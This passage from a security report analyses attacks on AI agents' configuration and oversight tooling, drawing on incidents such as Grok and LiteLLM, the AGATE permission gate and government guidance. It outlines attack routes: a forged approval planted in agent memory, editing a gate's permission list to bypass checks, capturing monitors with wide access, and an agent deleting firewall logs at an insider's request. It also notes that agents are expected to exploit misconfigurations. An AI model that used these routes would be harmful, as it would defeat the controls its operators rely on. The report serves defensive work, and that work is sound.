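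Outsiders also raised most of the alarms. There are exceptions, such as LiteLLM's staff, who quickly noticed the configuration file they had published by mistake in May. But a company that makes it hard for outsiders to report problems loses its most productive source of warnings. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends that developers of advanced agents set up channels for reports from affected third parties.

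### What the published cases leave out

Security firms found many of the flaws in AI products, and they choose which companies to test. A flaw at McKinsey brings them more publicity than the same flaw at an obscure manufacturer, and they seldom publish failed attempts to break in. The number of published flaws therefore doesn't indicate what share of companies is vulnerable.

Quiet compromises are missing for a different reason. Suppose that intruders tamper with 100 companies' agents in a year, 80 of them carelessly and 20 carefully, and that victims discover half of the careless intrusions but only 5% of the careful ones. The public would then hear of

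80 × 0.5 = 40 careless intrusions and 20 × 0.05 = 1 careful one.

In an invented example, careful intruders carry out a fifth of all attacks but only about 2% of the known ones. Many of the actual known cases were clumsy, including the March malware in LiteLLM and the May edit to Grok's prompt.

This doesn't prove that attacks on configuration are more common than they seem relative to prompt injection. Some prompt injections are missing from the record too, because a company whose agent leaked a file after reading a malicious email may never connect the two events. Companies whose consoles kept intruders out are also missing. The cases show which attacks are possible and how they work, but not how often each route succeeds.

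### Does adding oversight add risk?

Intruders used SolarWinds' monitoring product to reach its customers and the Trivy scanner to reach LiteLLM, and Triton attacked a safety system. These cases suggest an argument against adding more oversight tooling:

1. To watch or stop a system, a tool needs wide access to it.
2. Wide access makes the tool valuable to an attacker.
3. So adding oversight can add risk.

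Only some oversight tools need wide access. Trivy had to read LiteLLM's code and components, but it did not need the publishing credentials that it leaked. Oversight tools get much of their access because it makes them easier to install. But a program that approves each of an agent's actions does have to see all of them, and one that removes malware has to be able to delete files.

The claim that access attracts attackers has better support. One altered scanner gave TeamPCP credentials from several organisations at once, and Orion's wide access was just as useful to the SolarWinds attackers.

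Whether a particular tool makes a company safer or less safe depends on how much harm it prevents and how much it makes possible. Suppose the retailer expects an intruder to hijack its agents once in ten years, at a cost of £100,000. The expected loss is £10,000 a year. A monitor that can intervene prevents half of that. But it holds administrator credentials for all the retailer's systems, and an intruder takes it over once in fifty years, at a cost of £500,000. The expected loss becomes

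£5,000 + £10,000 = £15,000 a year,

so the retailer was better off without it. Now suppose the monitor only receives copies of the logs. It prevents just 30% of the original loss, because a person has to act on its warnings, but a break-in costs £50,000. The expected loss is

£7,000 + £1,000 = £8,000 a year.

With these invented figures, the weaker monitor is the better choice. Real monitors have helped. Security software blocked the malware at the larger Polish heat and power plant, and StepSecurity's tool flagged the tj-actions attack within about an hour. A company should therefore try to give its oversight tools less power, so that an attacker gains less by capturing them, before it considers having fewer of them.

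A read-only monitor receives data but sends no commands, so an intruder who captures it learns a lot but can't issue a refund. The retailer responds more slowly with this design, and an agent can move money before anyone opens an alert. Read access can also expose secrets, such as the working keys in LiteLLM's logs, so the retailer should remove them before the monitor receives its copy of the data.

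The power to stop an agent can belong to a separate control that does nothing else. An attacker who took over this control could halt the complaints desk on its busiest day but could not redirect it. False alarms would also interrupt the agent's work. The control has to work even when an attacker has taken over everything else. A stop button inside the console fails if the console is compromised, but the payment provider can still block the agent's credential from outside.

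An unalterable log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, and neither the agent nor the console's administrators control where it is stored. A copy in such a log would have preserved the records that staff at the smaller Polish plant erased when they restored their controllers. The log takes up storage, and mistakes in it are permanent, so if a customer's card number gets in, the retailer can't simply remove it. It can also preserve a misleading entry, such as one recording that Lilli's own software had changed Lilli's prompts.

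American officials seem to accept that monitors themselves need protection. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as one of their ten key practices.

### A gate that depends on its own settings

Some defences put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works with DeepSeek Harness, OpenClaw and another coding agent, OpenCode. The checkpoint determines whether anyone with authority permitted an action, and whether the data in the request may go where the agent is sending it. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so persuasive text cannot change them.

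One of the tests closely resembles the retailer's case. The agent should process two refunds if a standing authorisation exists, and otherwise ask for confirmation. An attacker has planted a note in the agent's memory claiming that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. A model might accept the note as approval, but AGATE accepts authority only from the operator's list of permitted tools and limits, or from an approval recorded by the agent's software. An approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. When the operator's list was empty, AGATE refused the refund.

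The result depends on that list. Across twelve business scenarios, AGATE refused eleven requests for lack of authority when the list was empty, but only five when it broadly allowed 22 tools. These figures count refusals rather than prevented attacks, and the researchers did not measure whether legitimate work still got done with an empty list. Even so, if the list already permits refunds, the forged note no longer has to pass the authority check. Somebody who can edit the list can therefore bypass that check without deceiving the model or AGATE.

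Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They include the policy, the stored approvals, the evidence records and the underlying machine's access controls among the parts that must be trustworthy. They assume that an outside attacker can't directly change the policy or the mechanisms that enforce it, which excludes an intruder like the one who obtained an owner's credential at LiteLLM. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly assume in *SAFEHARNESS* that the attacker can't modify the harness's code. Under that assumption, their four-layer defence reduced attackers' success by about 42% on average compared with no protection.

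The researchers tried to test whether AGATE protects itself by having an agent reach the gate's own files, but the test looked in a default location that the real installation didn't use, so it didn't settle the question. Their collection of attacks suggests that the question matters. Eleven of the attacks they ran without AGATE targeted a defence's own settings or records, and eight of those worked on at least one of two agent programs. That proportion can't be generalised, because it is inflated by attacks that the researchers added to the collection only after they had worked.

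AGATE also has ordinary weaknesses. In a simulated mailbox clean-up, it refused a request, but the agent then changed the parameters and got a deletion request through. It also refused requests in six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing text it had read. In OpenCode, AGATE could record a suspicious action but not prevent it. Replaying the stored events always produced the same account of events, but in an earlier installation one effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished and never appeared in the log.

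A gate of this kind still makes the problem smaller. Companies revise system prompts constantly, but a list of permitted tools and refund limits may stay the same for months. A short list that rarely changes is much easier to lock, for instance by requiring signatures from two people, than everything an agent reads.

### What official guidance recommends

In guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Lilli would not meet the first condition, because McKinsey's consultants may put confidential client data into it.

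The agencies illustrate excessive privilege with a hypothetical purchasing agent that has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent took these actions. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when needed, and keeping a register of valid agents and keys.

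Systems should refuse any key that is not in the register. If LiteLLM's staff had started a new register in May and added only the keys they still needed, the master key they forgot to cancel would have stopped working. But forgetting to add a legitimate key would interrupt somebody's work.

For configuration, the guidance warns about poorly separated agents (as in Dialogflow CX), outdated lists of permitted actions, and outside components with more privileges than they need. The remedies include settings that fail safely, saved versions that staff can restore, and cryptographic checks on an agent's tasks and constraints. The agencies also suggest comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. That could expose a rewritten prompt in a system like Lilli, if the intruder couldn't also rewrite the baseline. Most of this advice is about what the agent may do,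 and the agencies give less attention to which employees may edit it, which was the problem at xAI and in Dialogflow.

The agencies advise that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. ChatGPT's agent builder broke this rule when it let one conversation both describe a task and switch off approvals. In another invented example, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and would use several independent monitors to check one another. They admit that agents can act faster than people can watch, and that long, repetitive logs make it hard to find what matters. Using several monitors also adds more tools that need protection.

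The guidance describes methods for testing agent security as still developing, and says that gaps in them make reliable validation nearly impossible. Most of its recommendations apply established security practices to agents, and it gives no measurements of how well they work there. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report similar views from a public consultation by NIST, the American standards institute. Respondents widely agreed that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting for agents.

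More recent American documents refer to "super intelligence" because an executive order in September told agencies to use that term for all AI. The *Key Practices*, published in October, mainly concern agents that do something significant nobody instructed them to do, so they exclude actions caused by prompt injection. Many of the precautions are the same as those against attacks, such as least privilege and ways to shut an agent down quickly. NIST, NSA and CISA also tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so a weak setting is a risk even if no outsider knows about it.

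They also recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway. This is sensible, but LiteLLM shows how attractive a gateway becomes to attackers when it also holds the keys to every model provider. A gateway that only restricts which addresses an agent can contact doesn't need those keys, so a company could keep traffic control separate from key storage.

Formal standards for agents are less advanced. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI, and it covers configuration settings, among other components. In late October, its versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December.

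Public catalogues also cover attacks more fully than remedies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and more than ten new mitigations. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since one mitigation can address many techniques. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer readers to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). Zhang and colleagues cite that list, published in December 2025, as one reason to treat a defence's own settings as a target.

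Companies can fix the most common faults without waiting for these drafts. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) covers networks in general, but the weaknesses that the agency's teams keep finding are familiar: default configurations, poor separation and inadequate monitoring. NSA reports that its recommended precautions held up against AI-generated attack plans.

### Matching protections to cases

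| Case | Would probably have stopped it | Would only have revealed it | Failed, or lacks evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Software that rejects unreviewed edits (May); tests of the complete prompt (July) | An automatic public history of the prompt | Review, if the owner orders the change |
| Lilli | A login on every interface; a separate account for editing prompts | A version history stored elsewhere | Earlier security tests, which missed the flaw |
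| OpenClaw | A compulsory strong password; a panel closed to the internet | Internet scans | Warnings during installation |
| Dialogflow CX | Isolation between agents | Logs of playbook edits, in part | Google's data perimeter, which code blocks bypassed |
| Coding agents | Administrators' settings that no project can override | A record of changes to settings | One trust prompt for a whole folder |
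| Industrial plants | Two-factor logins (Ukraine); key switches in the locked position (Triton) | Independent measurements | Lists of approved programs (Ukraine) |
| Release pipelines | A read-only credential (Amazon Q); pinning (tj-actions) | Comparing hashes (Codecov) | Build records, when the source itself is malicious |
| LiteLLM | Pinning and isolated scans (March); cancelling one key (October) | Approval tied to a physical device | Signed releases |

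Most judgements about what would have stopped an attack are made in hindsight. A determined attacker who met a login page might have looked for another way in. The evidence is better where the same attack reached both protected and unprotected targets, as happened with pinned and unpinned users of tj-actions, with LiteLLM's Docker image and its PyPI package in March, and with default and changed passwords in Poland. The protected targets escaped in all three cases, though these weren't controlled experiments.

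The right protection also depends on the attacker. A login would have kept strangers out of Lilli, but it does not stop the Dialogflow contractor, who is supposed to have an account. Isolating agents from each other and requiring a second person to approve code changes are more useful against the contractor. Neither helps much against an owner who can overrule the reviewers, so a customer such as the Pentagon needs its own safeguards.

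Narrow, short-lived credentials would have helped in more of these cases than any other measure. They would have blocked the outsider at Amazon, reduced the value of what the intruder took from CircleCI, and confined LiteLLM's October attacker to an experimental tool. They also take less work than rebuilding a pipeline. But they don't protect a system that lacks a login or prevent a harmful edit by someone authorized to make it.

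Signatures and approval prompts have worked less well than their popularity suggests. LiteLLM's malicious October release carried a valid signature, and few of Anthropic's testers refused an obviously dangerous command. Both still have narrower uses. A signature exposes tampering after a release, and a prompt can work if it appears rarely and describes one specific change, such as a higher refund limit.

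There is almost no evidence on whether several newer measures work. Nobody has published a test of whether several monitors checking one another would catch an edited system prompt, or whether comparing an agent's objectives with a baseline would cause too many false alarms. Such tests would be fairly easy to run. A company could have a trusted employee make a small, harmful-looking edit to a copy of its agent, without telling the security team, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.
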